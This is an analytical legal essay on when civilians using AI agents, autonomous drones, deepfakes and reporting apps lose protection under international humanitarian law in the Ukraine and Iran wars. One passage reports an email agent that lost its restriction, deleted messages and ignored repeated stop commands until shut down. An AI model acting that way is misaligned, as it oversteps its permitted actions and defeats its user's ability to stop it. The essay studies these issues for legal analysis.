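Alice Saito and Phan Xuan Tan, researchers at two Tokyo universities, and the lawyer Harold Godsoe examine cases in which AI does more than help with the writing. They assume that the harm is serious enough and that the hacker acts for one side, which leaves only direct causation in question. They then compare three volunteers.

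The first hacker asks a commercial language model to draft a program for attacking Russian military infrastructure, then edits it and runs it herself. She chooses the target and starts the attack, so the harm follows from her act in one causal step.

The second uses an agent that chooses its own steps but asks her to approve each one before acting. It may propose things she would never have thought of. Saito and colleagues still place her within the ordinary test, since she makes every decision that leads to the harm. But they warn that her approval means less as systems get better at framing the options they present. A volunteer who approves steps she barely understands is in no better legal position, because she still decides that they should happen.

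The third gives a team of agents a goal, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider. She sets some operating limits, launches the system and leaves it to run. Over the following hours or days the agents plan, adapt and eventually disrupt the provider. Saito and colleagues knew of no volunteer in the war who had done this by June 2026, but they consider the technical barrier low. In April Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had by itself found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure.

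They argue that the third volunteer falls outside both routes to direct causation. The harm does not follow in one step, because after she leaves, the agents decide which weakness to pursue, when to act and how to respond to defences. They accept that the ICRC treats mines and booby traps as direct causes of harm, even when these go off long after they are laid. But in their view, the person who lays a mine has already made the decision that matters. They say the same of the person who writes a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Nobody knows in advance which machines a worm will reach, but it follows rules that its author wrote, whereas an agent makes new decisions from information it gathers along the way.

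In their view, the integral-part rule does not cover her either, for two reasons. First, the rule combines several people's contributions to one operation, as in the ICRC's example of a drone strike. Here she is the only person, since IHL has no category for software as a participant. Second, the rule requires a concrete and coordinated operation. The drone strike is planned before anyone takes part in it, whereas the agents' operation is worked out only as they carry it out.

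The third volunteer therefore falls into the same legal category as scientists, donors and arms workers, who keep their protection. Saito and colleagues see this as a fault in the test, because she has deliberately sent a system against a military target. They add that nobody could tell when a loss of protection began or ended, because there is no human act after the launch that anyone could observe.

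### How much the user decided

Saito and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how much the user had decided at launch, which they divide into five levels.

| Level | What the user fixes | What the system chooses | Does the ICRC's test cope, in their view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique | Yes |
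| 3 | Target | The method | With more dispute |
| 4 | A class of targets or an area to work in | Targets within it, and methods | With more dispute |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution | No |

An instruction to stop one named computer from controlling the fuel supply at a certain base is Level 3. An instruction to disrupt fuel distribution at that base is Level 4, and one to disrupt the army's fuel distribution in general is Level 5. The same agent can run at any of these levels. The level depends only on the instruction, regardless of whether the user later approves each step or leaves the agent unsupervised.

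The scale is useful, but it undermines the paper's main example. The paper places the third volunteer at Level 5 because she specified only an objective. Yet she named a military logistics provider, and the paper says the target organisation was fixed when she configured the system. By the paper's own definitions she is nearer to Level 4, where it says the existing test still works. To reach Level 5 she would have to tell the agents to hinder Russian military logistics and let them find the companies.

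They would like companies that host agents to log the level of each launch as evidence of what the user decided. They concede that this would miss the people who worry them most, who run agents on their own machines and leave no such log.

### Launching as the harmful act

An obvious objection to Saito and colleagues is that the third volunteer does not depend on anyone else to cause the harm. On this view, launching a system at a chosen enemy target is her hostile act, just as laying a mine would be. Saito and colleagues discuss this objection using worms as the example, and reject it because a worm carries out decisions that a person has made, whereas an agent makes its own.

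That difference is real, but it probably does not matter to the test. The ICRC usually treats the person who plants a bomb as a direct participant in hostilities, but not the person who makes it. After the bomb is made, someone else still has to decide whether to plant it. In the third volunteer's case, no other person has to decide anything before the network is disrupted. Her software makes the intervening decisions, but she started it for this purpose, and the enemy has nobody else to stop. Because loss of protection rests on military necessity rather than blame, the lack of anyone else to stop seems a stronger argument for treating her as a participant than the number of decisions her software made is against it.

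The comparison with a mine also supports Saito and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. A person who lays a mine on a road decides exactly how it will explode, but not whether it will kill a soldier or a farmer. The third volunteer decides whom her agents will attack and leaves open how they will do it. IHL is concerned above all with who and what is attacked, so on the most important point she has decided more than the person who laid the mine.

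A commander who orders a saboteur to disable a depot takes a direct part in the sabotage, even if he leaves the method to the saboteur. Saito and colleagues could answer that the integral-part rule applies here because it connects the acts of two people. But then a commander could regain civilian protection by giving the same order to an agent instead. Their reading would also reward carelessness, since volunteers could be attacked if they checked every step but not if they let the agents run unsupervised. Saito and colleagues would probably agree that both results are absurd, since they criticize the test for producing them. The disagreement is over whether the test has to be read that way.

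The reply is weaker at Level 5. Suppose a volunteer tells an agent to do whatever it can to hurt the Russian war effort, with no particular attack in mind. The ICRC insists on a specific act when it distinguishes fighting from building up capacity. She still differs from an arms worker, because she has launched the weapon. The harder question for her may be the threshold of harm, which requires that the act be *likely* to harm the enemy's military. A vague instruction to a weak agent will probably achieve nothing, so it does not meet the threshold. The same instruction to a much stronger agent might. Her legal position would then depend partly on how capable the agent is, which she may misjudge and the enemy cannot see.

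Agents can also stray beyond their targets. If they move from the logistics provider's network into a hospital's, the volunteer has still taken a direct part in hostilities, because the test depends on the harm that was likely when she acted. She may also have violated IHL, because the ICRC's third rule requires hackers to research the effects of an operation beforehand and to stop if they do not understand the consequences, and she cannot stop agents she has left unattended. If she sends agents to deface a newspaper's website and they break into an army network without her instruction, she probably keeps her protection, because she did not design the act to harm the army.

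### After the user has stopped

If the launch is the hostile act, the civilian's loss of protection from attack can be timed. Lawyers disagree about how long it lasts after the launch, and many of those whose views Greipl and colleagues report would limit it to the time she controls the operation.

Applied to agents, this means that a volunteer who can still stop or redirect her agents could remain a lawful target for days, while one who gives up that ability stops being a target as soon as she has launched them. Yet the ICRC's third rule requires volunteers to keep control, to protect civilians.

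One solution would be to distinguish between having control of the agents and using it. A volunteer who watches the agents and gives them new instructions is still taking part, but one who is asleep with a stop button on her phone is not. Attacking her would gain the enemy very little, because the agents would continue without her, and it might kill the only person able to stop them. On this view, she resembles someone who has laid a mine and gone home. The enemy can still arrest and prosecute her if it can reach her. It may also attack the computer running the agents if that computer has become a military objective, though it must count the people around it as civilians.

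The wording that Greipl and colleagues report, under which a person loses protection while she "has control", seems to support the opposite conclusion. It also assumes that users know whether they have control. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent, a system that ordinary people run on their own accounts, was told to suggest emails for its user to delete but to take no action itself. It lost that restriction along the way, started deleting emails, and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut down the process, according to research that Saito and colleagues cite. A hacker whose agent would ignore a stop command could likewise believe she had control when she did not.

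An older dispute about repeated participation in hostilities applies to people who use their agents for hacking every evening. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree whether a series of cyber operations makes a person a continuous participant or an intermittent one.

### Autonomous drones

Saito and colleagues write only about cyber operations, but their argument would apply equally to a civilian who launches an armed drone that chooses its own targets.

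If she enters the coordinates of an enemy ammunition truck and the drone flies there, she directly causes the harm on any view. Views start to differ when she releases a drone to search a stretch of road and attack any vehicle it recognises as a tank. Saito and colleagues could compare that drone to a mine, because she fixed in advance what would trigger it. But if the drone carries an agent that has only a general objective and decides for itself where to fly, what to attack and when, she would be treated under their reasoning like the workers who built it. Enemy soldiers who watched her launch it could then lawfully shoot down the drone, but not shoot her.

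If the launch is the hostile act, she takes a direct part in both cases. Her participation begins when she sets out for the launch site with the drone and ends when she has withdrawn, unless she goes on directing the drone. The enemy therefore has more time to attack a drone pilot than a hacker, who does not have to travel. Under the control-based view, she might remain a target at home for as long as she could call the drone back.

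Whichever answer is right, she violates IHL if she launches a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a place where both are present. The soldiers on the road also have another reason to prefer the second answer. They can see a civilian release an armed drone towards them, but not whether its software follows a stored list of targets or makes its own plan.

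## Propaganda and other influence work

A volunteer who makes videos for her side runs far less legal risk than one who hacks the enemy's army or reports its positions. Armies have long used propaganda, and IHL does not prohibit most of it. A civilian can lose her protection from attack because of a message only in unusual cases, mainly when it misdirects troops or sends people into danger during a particular operation.

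### Why propaganda is indirect participation

The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* separates the conduct of hostilities from the "general war effort", such as making weapons and repairing roads, and from "war sustaining activities", meaning political, economic and media support for that effort. It lists political propaganda and growing food among the war-sustaining activities. A propagandist is therefore legally even further from the fighting than a worker in a shell factory, who keeps her protection from direct attack.

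A film that persuades thousands of men to enlist may help an army more than any lookout does. But it harms the enemy only after the men have joined, trained and gone to the front, and other people make the decisions at each step.

A volunteer with a commercial video generator can make a hundred propaganda films, but making more of them does not change their legal category. Each film can weaken the enemy's army only by changing what people think, so if one does no direct military harm, neither do the others.

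Propaganda still counts as support, however much it matters to a war, because importance is not the legal test. *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes from the 2026 Iran war that information warfare and conventional campaigns are increasingly difficult to separate. That may be good advice for strategists, but if persuading people were enough to make someone a lawful target, the enemy could attack journalists, politicians and anyone who shares a post.

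In *Propaganda in Armed Conflict*, Lettner (2024) applies the three-part test for direct participation to civilians who spread Ukrainian propaganda and concludes that they are not direct participants. Lettner thinks the threshold of harm may be met, because the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts severe mental suffering as injury and researchers have linked media coverage of war to post-traumatic symptoms. This is generous, because the Yugoslavia tribunal judgment Lettner relies on required a grave and long-term disadvantage to a person's ability to lead a normal life, which a patriotic post will almost never cause. Lettner's doubts about direct causation are more convincing, and they are enough to rule out direct participation.

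Lettner also worries about propaganda that glorifies civilian fighters, such as a Ukrainian Instagram video from April 2022 in which a voice lists the ingredients of a petrol bomb as the recipe for courage. People who follow such encouragement would usually become lawful targets without gaining a combatant's immunity, though Lettner writes that they would take on the status of combatants. The video's makers keep their civilian protection because they did not prepare anyone for a particular attack.

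The volume of messages can matter legally when they go to the enemy's army instead of the public. Suppose a volunteer uses an AI model to invent thousands of sightings, with pictures, and sends them to the enemy's reporting app until analysts can no longer find the real ones. She is disrupting a military information system rather than persuading anyone. If the army is using that system to direct its fire, she is probably taking a direct part in hostilities.

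### Forged orders and false alarms

Suppose a civilian clones an enemy colonel's voice with a commercial tool and uses the fake voice to order an enemy company off a bridge a few minutes before her own side attacks it. Disrupting a deployment is military harm, so the act meets the threshold of harm. It also clearly has a belligerent nexus, because it is meant to help her side against the enemy.

Direct causation is difficult to establish, because the soldiers on the bridge decide for themselves to obey the forged order. The ICRC considers voluntary human shields who deter an air strike to be indirect participants for a similar reason, because they affect the attacker's decision and not his weapons. But that attacker knows the facts when he decides, while the soldiers are carrying out a choice that the volunteer made for them. The forged order is also an integral part of the assault, so it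 does not need to cause the harm in one step. The ICRC's examples do not include a forged order, but its rule seems to cover one. A false report of tanks in the east, sent to draw the reserves away from an attack in the west, would have the same effect.

In March 2022, hackers posted a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked soldiers to lay down their weapons. The appeal was to the whole army and concerned no particular operation, and Zelensky quickly disowned it. The video was unlikely to harm Ukraine's army, so making it probably did not meet the threshold of harm.

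On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, somebody hacked BadeSaba, an Iranian religious calendar app with five million downloads. *“AI垃圾宣传时代”，美伊信息战如何过招* (Feng and Liu, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that users received messages urging the armed forces to lay down their arms and side with the people. It says some observers attribute the hack to the United States and Israel, and it mentions no use of AI. The timing links the messages more closely to a military operation than most propaganda is. Still, a soldier who deserts because of an open appeal makes his own decision, as he would after reading a leaflet, so the appeal alone looks like indirect participation in hostilities.

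### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and names misinformation as an example. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* lists bogus orders that appear to come from the enemy's commander among the permitted ruses. A volunteer who tricks enemy troops into leaving a bridge therefore breaks no rule of IHL by lying, although the enemy may lawfully shoot her while she is doing it.

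The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* gives pretending to surrender and misusing protected signs such as the red cross as the classic examples. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, dispute how much harm the prohibition requires. The United States holds that the prohibition does not cover capture.

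Lettner wrongly classes unintentional falsehoods as ruses and deliberate ones as perfidy. Every ruse is deliberate, and perfidy differs in the kind of trust it abuses.

Deepfakes can be used for perfidy. In the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crocket describe a commander who receives a forged video in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the enemy is about to surrender and orders him to stand down. The enemy's troops then walk up to his lines and attack. The deception is perfidious because the commander held his fire out of a legal duty to spare people who surrender. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* gives another example, in which a deepfaked ICRC representative invites commanders to peace talks so that the other side can ambush them on the way.

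A volunteer can also break the law by misusing an emblem in a forgery, even if the forgery hurts nobody. *Cyber deception during armed conflict*, a worked legal scenario from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), treats improper use of recognised emblems as a separate prohibition from perfidy.

### What IHL forbids in any message

Some messages are unlawful whether or not their author is a direct participant. *Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, 2023) sets out the main limits. It discusses the publication of prisoners' pictures and three kinds of message.

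The first limit is that a party to a conflict must not encourage anyone to violate IHL. The International Court of Justice established this in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha conclude that using online platforms to encourage violence against civilians, civilian objects, or wounded or captured soldiers is prohibited. The court was addressing states, but individuals must not encourage violations either. The ICRC includes this prohibition in its eight rules for hackers, and the Genocide Convention makes it a crime for anyone to incite genocide directly and publicly.

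IHL also prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha think hacking a network to send false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if the aim is to keep people in terror or drive them from their homes. IHL prohibits some threats against soldiers too, including threats to kill or torture prisoners and declarations that there will be no survivors.

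Lawyers disagree about how much deliberate panic this covers. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the view that a false Twitter message about a deadly epidemic is neither an attack nor a threat of one. Völkerrechtsblog applies the same reasoning to a deepfake in which a president and a general discuss an imminent nuclear strike on a foreign capital. It concludes, with regret, that releasing the video to cause panic would be lawful, because nobody would foresee physical injury.

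That conclusion is doubtful. An epidemic is not violence, but the nuclear video conveys a threat of violence, even if its makers attribute the threat to someone else. The article also accepts that parties must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and it is hard to see how a party could do that while trying to panic whole cities.

IHL specifically protects humanitarian work. Anyone may criticise an aid organisation or expose its misuse of funds. But Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha argue that disinformation intended to obstruct relief is hard to reconcile with IHL, and that a party violates its duty to respect aid workers if it spreads falsehoods that it can expect to lead to attacks on them. An AI-made video of a Red Cross truck unloading rifles could easily lead to such attacks.

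Costa Rica's official position on cyber operations also lists limits on information operations, including bans on incitement, terror, threats to take no prisoners, and propaganda by an occupying power to make people enlist in its forces.

These rules still leave out much harmful deception. *Liar's War* (2020), in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, describes how disinformation can expose civilians to retaliation, distort information they need to survive, and cause severe mental suffering. It argues that these harms are too grave for the law to keep treating wartime disinformation as a permissible ruse. An article on Just Security likewise argues that lawyers should revisit the assumption that nearly all disinformation short of perfidy is allowed.

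Human rights law partly fills the gap. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and Lettner notes that the EU's court relied on this requirement when it upheld a ban on RT France, a Russian state broadcaster. Such bans can stop propagandists from spreading their message, but do not make them lawful targets of attack.

### Three messages compared

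Suppose a volunteer uses the same AI tools to make a patriotic video, a fake evacuation notice, and a forged order for an enemy company to surrender just as her side assaults its trench.

| Message | Direct participation in hostilities? | Does IHL forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriotic video | No | No, unless it encourages war crimes or breaks another specific rule |
| Forged surrender order, timed to an assault | Probably yes | No, if the attackers spare the soldiers who surrender |
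| Fake evacuation notice that sends civilians into danger | Depends on the operation behind it | Yes |

The forged order resembles the colonel's voice at the bridge, except that soldiers who obey it will come out with their hands up. The law protects them from the moment they surrender, even if they were tricked into it. The order is a lawful ruse if the attackers take them prisoner. But if the attackers plan to shoot them as they emerge, the attackers commit a war crime, and a volunteer who knows of the plan helps them commit it.

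The evacuation notice has the least predictable effect on her status. If she knows that her side is about to shell a road and sends families down it, their deaths meet the threshold of harm, and her notice is an integral part of the operation that kills them. If she instead wants the families to block a road that enemy reinforcements need, the harm is military, comparable to the ICRC's example of civilians who block a road to cover a retreat. The families keep their protection in both cases because they are only trying to get to safety.

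If the notice is not tied to a military operation and people only spend a cold night in a field, she probably keeps her protection from attack. She has still violated the duty to spare civilians and given them a reason to ignore the next warning, which may be real.

### AI-made material in Ukraine and Iran

Early in the war in Ukraine, propagandists succeeded without AI. On 27 February 2022 an official Ukrainian account celebrated the "Ghost of Kyiv", an ace pilot who supposedly dominated the skies over the capital. According to Lettner, the story came from a video game, and the authorities took two months to admit that it was false. By 2026 propagandists were also using commercial models. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found operators using its model for pro-Kremlin disinformation in Africa and Moldova.

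Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that AI-made material was only a small fraction of the misleading content in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, but several observers told Brookings researchers that the volume in the 2026 Iran war was unprecedented. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank hostile to Iran's government, cites a *New York Times* count of more than 110 different pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks. Many showed missile strikes or other battle scenes that never happened. Iranian accounts had already spread fake videos of burning Israeli landmarks during the shorter war of June 2025.

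States made or spread much of the best-known material themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, estimated that posts from Iranian embassies drew hundreds of millions of views in the first 50 days (cited in Soufan Center, 2026). The White House posted AI-generated videos that combined footage of air strikes with popular video effects, according to Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the United States, but it also quotes a US Army veteran who was disturbed at seeing war presented as a game.

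It is harder to say who is behind Explosive Media, a group in Tehran that turns the war into animated Lego scenes with rap music. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports that the group switched from Persian to English in about March 2026. Canada's foreign ministry estimates that at least 83 million people saw one of its videos that month. One of its makers told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in November that the group is independent, earns some of its income from music sales and receives part of an American soldier's salary. But a representative had earlier told the BBC that the Islamic Republic was a "customer", and the Canadian ministry thinks the group is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, a senior Iranian security official. The group therefore looks more like a contractor than a volunteer group.

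Private enthusiasts have copied the style. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) reports that the *New York Post* traced a set of viral pro-Iranian Lego videos to a nurse from Milwaukee in July 2026. He calls himself a "Lego journalist", and one of his AI-made videos shows the White House on fire, according to mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026). His is the clearest case of a civilian making popular war propaganda with AI tools and, as far as the reports show, without state backing.

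Neither the nurse nor a paid animator in Tehran takes a direct part in hostilities by making such videos, because payment does not change the causal link. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* describes Explosive Media as linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. If its animators were enrolled in the Corps, the United States could attack them as combatants during the war, even while they were drawing. A link to the Corps or a contract with it would not be enough to make them combatants. The article also says the group released videos depicting threats to Loomer, an American activist, and other pro-Israel figures. Threatening a few named people is mainly a matter for ordinary criminal law, but urging viewers to kill them as part of the war would be incitement to violate IHL.

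It is unclear how much any of this achieved, since view counts measure reach, not belief. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thinks the embassy posts helped recast Iran as a witty underdog. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded an outlet that investigates digital manipulation, makes a more modest claim in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. He thinks AI-made content misleads people most when it appears among real material, because they scroll past without looking closely. Old footage can also mislead people. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (October 2026) traced parts of a popular compilation to Lebanon and Gaza and found that other parts were fake.

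The best-documented harm from fakes may be the damage to the credibility of true reports. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) describes how the warring parties have dismissed real evidence of civilian deaths as fabricated. Convincing fakes make that excuse easier to believe. A volunteer who invents an atrocity to help her own side may therefore make it harder for the victims of a real one to prove what happened.

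## How states have used and treated civilian helpers

Governments have thanked civilians for reporting enemy positions, and have jailed or hanged civilians for reporting the positions of the government's own forces. How states treat these civilians, and how they justify it, helps make customary law. If armies openly claimed a right to shoot people who send in reports by phone, and other states accepted the claim, the ICRC's narrow reading of direct participation would become hard to defend.

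### Ukraine's appeals and its warnings

Ukraine recruited civilian helpers publicly. A parliamentary committee urged people to report Russian soldiers and collaborators to e-Enemy, the government's reporting chatbot, and thanked everyone who had joined "the people's intelligence". The armed forces presented the ePPO air-defence app by announcing that every citizen could now help to defend the country's skies. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour?* (Winther and Nilsson, 2023) quotes both appeals. Winther advises the Swedish Armed Forces on law as a reservist and Nilsson works for Sweden's defence research agency, so they were also writing about something Sweden might do one day.

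In February 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry told e-Enemy users to delete the pictures and the chat from their phones after reporting, because this "can save your life". The ministry evidently knew the danger if a Russian soldier searched a user's phone, but its advice did not mention that users might lose their legal protection while reporting. DeGroote suspects that the government feared a franker notice would discourage people from reporting.

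For a woman in an occupied village, the ministry's advice was probably more useful than a legal notice, since a soldier who finds her pictures is unlikely to consider whether she was directly participating in hostilities. But she had to come across the advice on Facebook. DeGroote proposes a notice on the app's opening screen. It would warn that using any phone near the fighting is dangerous, because soldiers may think the user is reporting them. It would also explain when a report amounts to direct participation, and that an attack on the user could then be lawful.

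Ukraine is much stricter with people who reveal the positions of its own troops. Article 114-2 of its Criminal Code, which parliament added in March 2022, punishes anyone who publishes the movement or position of Ukrainian forces without authorisation, if others could work out the location. The sentence can reach 12 years if the person intends the information to reach Russia, but the basic offence doesn't require that intent. A man who films a Ukrainian column from his balcony and posts the video to impress his friends can therefore go to prison, even though he is not acting for Russia and so has not taken a direct part in hostilities.

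Ukrainian officials have used Clearview AI's face search on people suspected of helping Russia. The government also appealed for volunteers of its own, who needed little more than a phone to help.

### A legal status for the hackers

The volunteers of the IT Army have only civilian status, and Ukraine has spent two years on a bill that could change that for some of them. A military working group drafted bill 12349, on the Cyber Forces of the Armed Forces of Ukraine, and the parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, received it in December 2024. Deputies adopted it at first reading on 9 October 2025 (Verkhovna Rada, 2025), with 255 votes in favour, according to Ukrinform's *Parliament approves creation of Ukraine's military Cyber Forces*.

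The bill then slowed down. In January 2026 the staff of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council called in the General Staff, the defence ministry, military intelligence and members of parliament to settle their differences over it (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349*, 2026). On 26 February the General Staff announced that the text for the second reading was ready (Interfax-Ukraine, *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading*, 2026). In June BlackSeaNews (2026) was still reporting a delay. On 10 November the serviceman Viktor Taran complained in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* (2026), an opinion piece in the magazine *Focus*, that the bill was stuck, while parliament had just given a first reading to a bill creating Space Forces that do not yet exist.

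Taran writes that Ukraine's military cyber units have fought since February 2022 without a proper legal basis, and that their attacks cost Russia $220 million in direct damage in 2025. The lack of a legal basis may well hurt these soldiers' pay and limit their units' powers, but it does not affect their status under IHL, because as members of the armed forces they are already combatants. The doubt is about the status of the civilians whom the bill would bring in beside them.

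Ukraine's cyber forces bill would create a reserve of people who can attack and defend computer networks. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's parliament backs creation of cyber forces in first reading*, reservists could serve for single tasks without formally joining the military. Ukrinform describes them as a "civilian component" of a military command. According to 24 Kanal's *Высокие зарплаты и серьезные задачи* (2026), the second-reading text provides for professional selection and lets reservists work from anywhere in the world if their commanders order it. Companies and volunteer organisations could assist. The draft also offers one-off rewards for successful operations. Sud.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026) puts the largest at over a million hryvnias, or more than $20,000.

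Suppose a reservist in Lviv breaks into a Russian military network on this command's orders. If Ukrainian law makes her a member of the armed forces, she is a combatant, and a Russian court may not punish her for the operation. If "civilian component" means what it appears to mean, she is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities under military orders. Russia may then attack her while she does it and prosecute her afterwards. Her lawyer could argue that she answers to a Ukrainian command and so belongs to the armed forces under Additional Protocol I, which both countries have joined, whatever national law calls her. She would still be safer if parliament settled the point by adding a sentence to the statute.

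CSIS's *Unpacking Ukraine's Future Cyber and Space Forces* presents the plan as a move away from the "hacktivist" model of the IT Army towards more formal offensive units. The official list of tasks in UNN's *The bill on the Cyber Forces of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* supports that reading, because the tasks are military, such as deterring cyberattacks, conducting military cyber operations and protecting the defence forces' networks. Knocking out food delivery services does not obviously belong on that list. But volunteers who prefer the IT Army and its leaderboard to a military selection process could stay in the IT Army.

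### Russia and people with phones

Vadim Shishimarin, a Russian sergeant, shot an unarmed Ukrainian civilian in the first days of the invasion because he and his comrades suspected the man was using his phone to report their position. A court in Kyiv convicted him in May 2022, in the first war-crimes trial of the war. The judges did not have to decide how the law treats a civilian who actually reports troop positions, because the soldiers only suspected the man of doing so.

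Other soldiers may have acted under orders. A Russian defector whose unit had been in Bucha told CNN in December 2022 that they had a "direct command to murder" anyone who shared the unit's position, soldier or civilian. In practice, the order seems to have covered far more people. "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them," he said. Winther and Nilsson, who quote the interview, mention a cynical reading, that the Russian authorities planted the story to explain killings they could not otherwise explain.

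Whatever its origin, an order like that has no basis in IHL. Soldiers must judge each person by what that person is doing and give them the benefit of the doubt. Winther and Nilsson therefore conclude that attacks based on a general presumption about people with phones violate IHL and may be war crimes.

They also point out that official reporting apps endanger people who never installed them as well as their users. The more civilians report on an army, the harder it becomes to convict a soldier of deliberately attacking civilians, because he can claim that he took his victim for a spotter. Ukraine advertised e-Enemy to the whole country, and Russian soldiers could read the advertisements too.

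Russia has used volunteers in much the same way as Ukraine. Its residents report drones through the Radar app, which weakens any Russian argument that a Ukrainian who does the same through ePPO has lost her civilian protection.

Russian citizens who report on Russian forces face a charge of treason, which has carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment since 2023. Russia has also pressed Ukrainians in occupied areas to take its passports, which exposes them to the same charge. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power try residents who spy on it, but allows the death penalty for spying only if the territory's law provided for it before the occupation. Ukraine had abolished the death penalty long before Russia took any of its land.

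### Arrests and executions in Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran already had a 2025 law that provides for death and the confiscation of all assets for cooperating with hostile states. A month into the war, judiciary spokesman Asghar Jahangir warned that under this law even sharing photographs or videos could count as intelligence cooperation if they might help the enemy to aim, according to Arab News' *Iran warns of death penalty, asset seizures for spying, aiding enemies* (2026). Iran International's *Filming targeted sites punishable by death, Iran judiciary says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who publish pictures of damaged sites are "effectively confirming whether strikes hit their targets".

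Jahangir had a point about the military value of such pictures, because an air force that knows it has missed will strike again. A person who sends the attacker a photograph to help it decide whether to do so may well be taking a direct part in hostilities, since her information is part of a specific attack that is still going on. But Iran's rule also covers someone who sends the same photograph to a television station for the public to see. Her picture might reach an American analyst, as any news report might, but it is not part of a military operation. The ban can also work against Iran, because Iranians with phones are the most likely source of evidence when a strike hits a school or a block of flats.

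Iran's early arrests included 20 people in the north-west whom prosecutors accused of sending Israel the locations of military and security sites, according to the semi-official agency Tasnim, cited in Reuters' *Iran arrests dozens accused of sharing information with Israel* (2026). In mid-March the police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, put the national total at 500. According to TRT World's *Iran has arrested 500 people on espionage charges* (2026), he said 250 of them had passed information, including about targeted sites, to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London that the authorities treat as an arm of Israeli intelligence. Iran International published *Iran police says 68 people were arrested over filming strike sites* (2026) on 23 March, and a week later the police in the southern province of Khuzestan announced 138 arrests in 72 hours.

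Nobody can say how many of the people arrested in Iran had helped anyone aim a missile. Arab News, relying on Iranian media, gives more than 1,000 arrests in the month. *IHRNGO Warns of Mass Arrests Amid War in Iran* (2026), from the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights, adds up the authorities' announcements and counts more than 2,000 by 24 March, most of them without names. The charges included spying, photographing sensitive sites, owning a Starlink satellite receiver and trying to organise protests. The group documented 38 arrests itself, including those of teachers, artists, students and a 15-year-old. HRANA's *At Least 9 Citizens Arrested in Various Provinces* reports a claim by the prosecutor of the north-eastern city of Bojnord that six people had sent pictures to foreign channels to identify places for attack, which would be an unusual way to pass on targets.

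Journalists came under the same suspicion. In April, Iran's judiciary ordered the authorities to freeze the accounts of at least 100 people, including 63 managers and staff of Iran International, according to CPJ's *Press freedom violations in the Middle East during the Iran war* (2026). Many of them live in Europe or the United States. CPJ also reports that a revolutionary court sentenced the photojournalist Yalda Moaiery to 15 years, partly for giving photographs to organisations with American links. She denies the charges and has appealed. Israel also tries to keep pictures of damage from the enemy, and its military censor restricts reports of where missiles have landed, but the punishments differ from Iran's.

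On 3 August Iran hanged Omid Behzad and Pouria Safvat. *伊朗处决两名为以色列工作的间谍* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on the Iranian agency Mehr and on Reuters, gives the fullest account. Investigators said that during the war Behzad repeatedly used map software to find the coordinates of military, police and security sites and sent them to a network linked to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The administrator of a Telegram channel allegedly promised him that the coordinates would be added to the Israeli army's target database once someone had checked them.

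According to the same account, Safvat sent Iran International pictures and details of important places, which aircraft then bombed. The investigators also accused him of filming Iranian air defences from the roof of a tall building during the 12-day war of June 2025. *Two Mossad operatives convicted of supplying security information to Israel executed* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, calls both men Mossad operatives.

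The case against them comes from the Iranian authorities, and Ynet's *Iran executes 2 men accused of spying for Mossad* (2026) notes that nobody could verify it independently. It is therefore better evidence of what Iran punishes than of what the men did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Executes Two Men Convicted of Spying for Israel* (2026) carries an AFP report that Iran had stepped up executions since the war began, many of them for alleged spying. RFE/RL's *Iran Hangs Two It Claims 'Spied' For Israel As Execution Surge Continues* reported no sign of a slowdown. In September Iran executed another man, Hossein Pedaran, for giving Israel information on missile sites, according to Press TV's *Man convicted of spying for Israel, providing information on missile sites executed* (2026).

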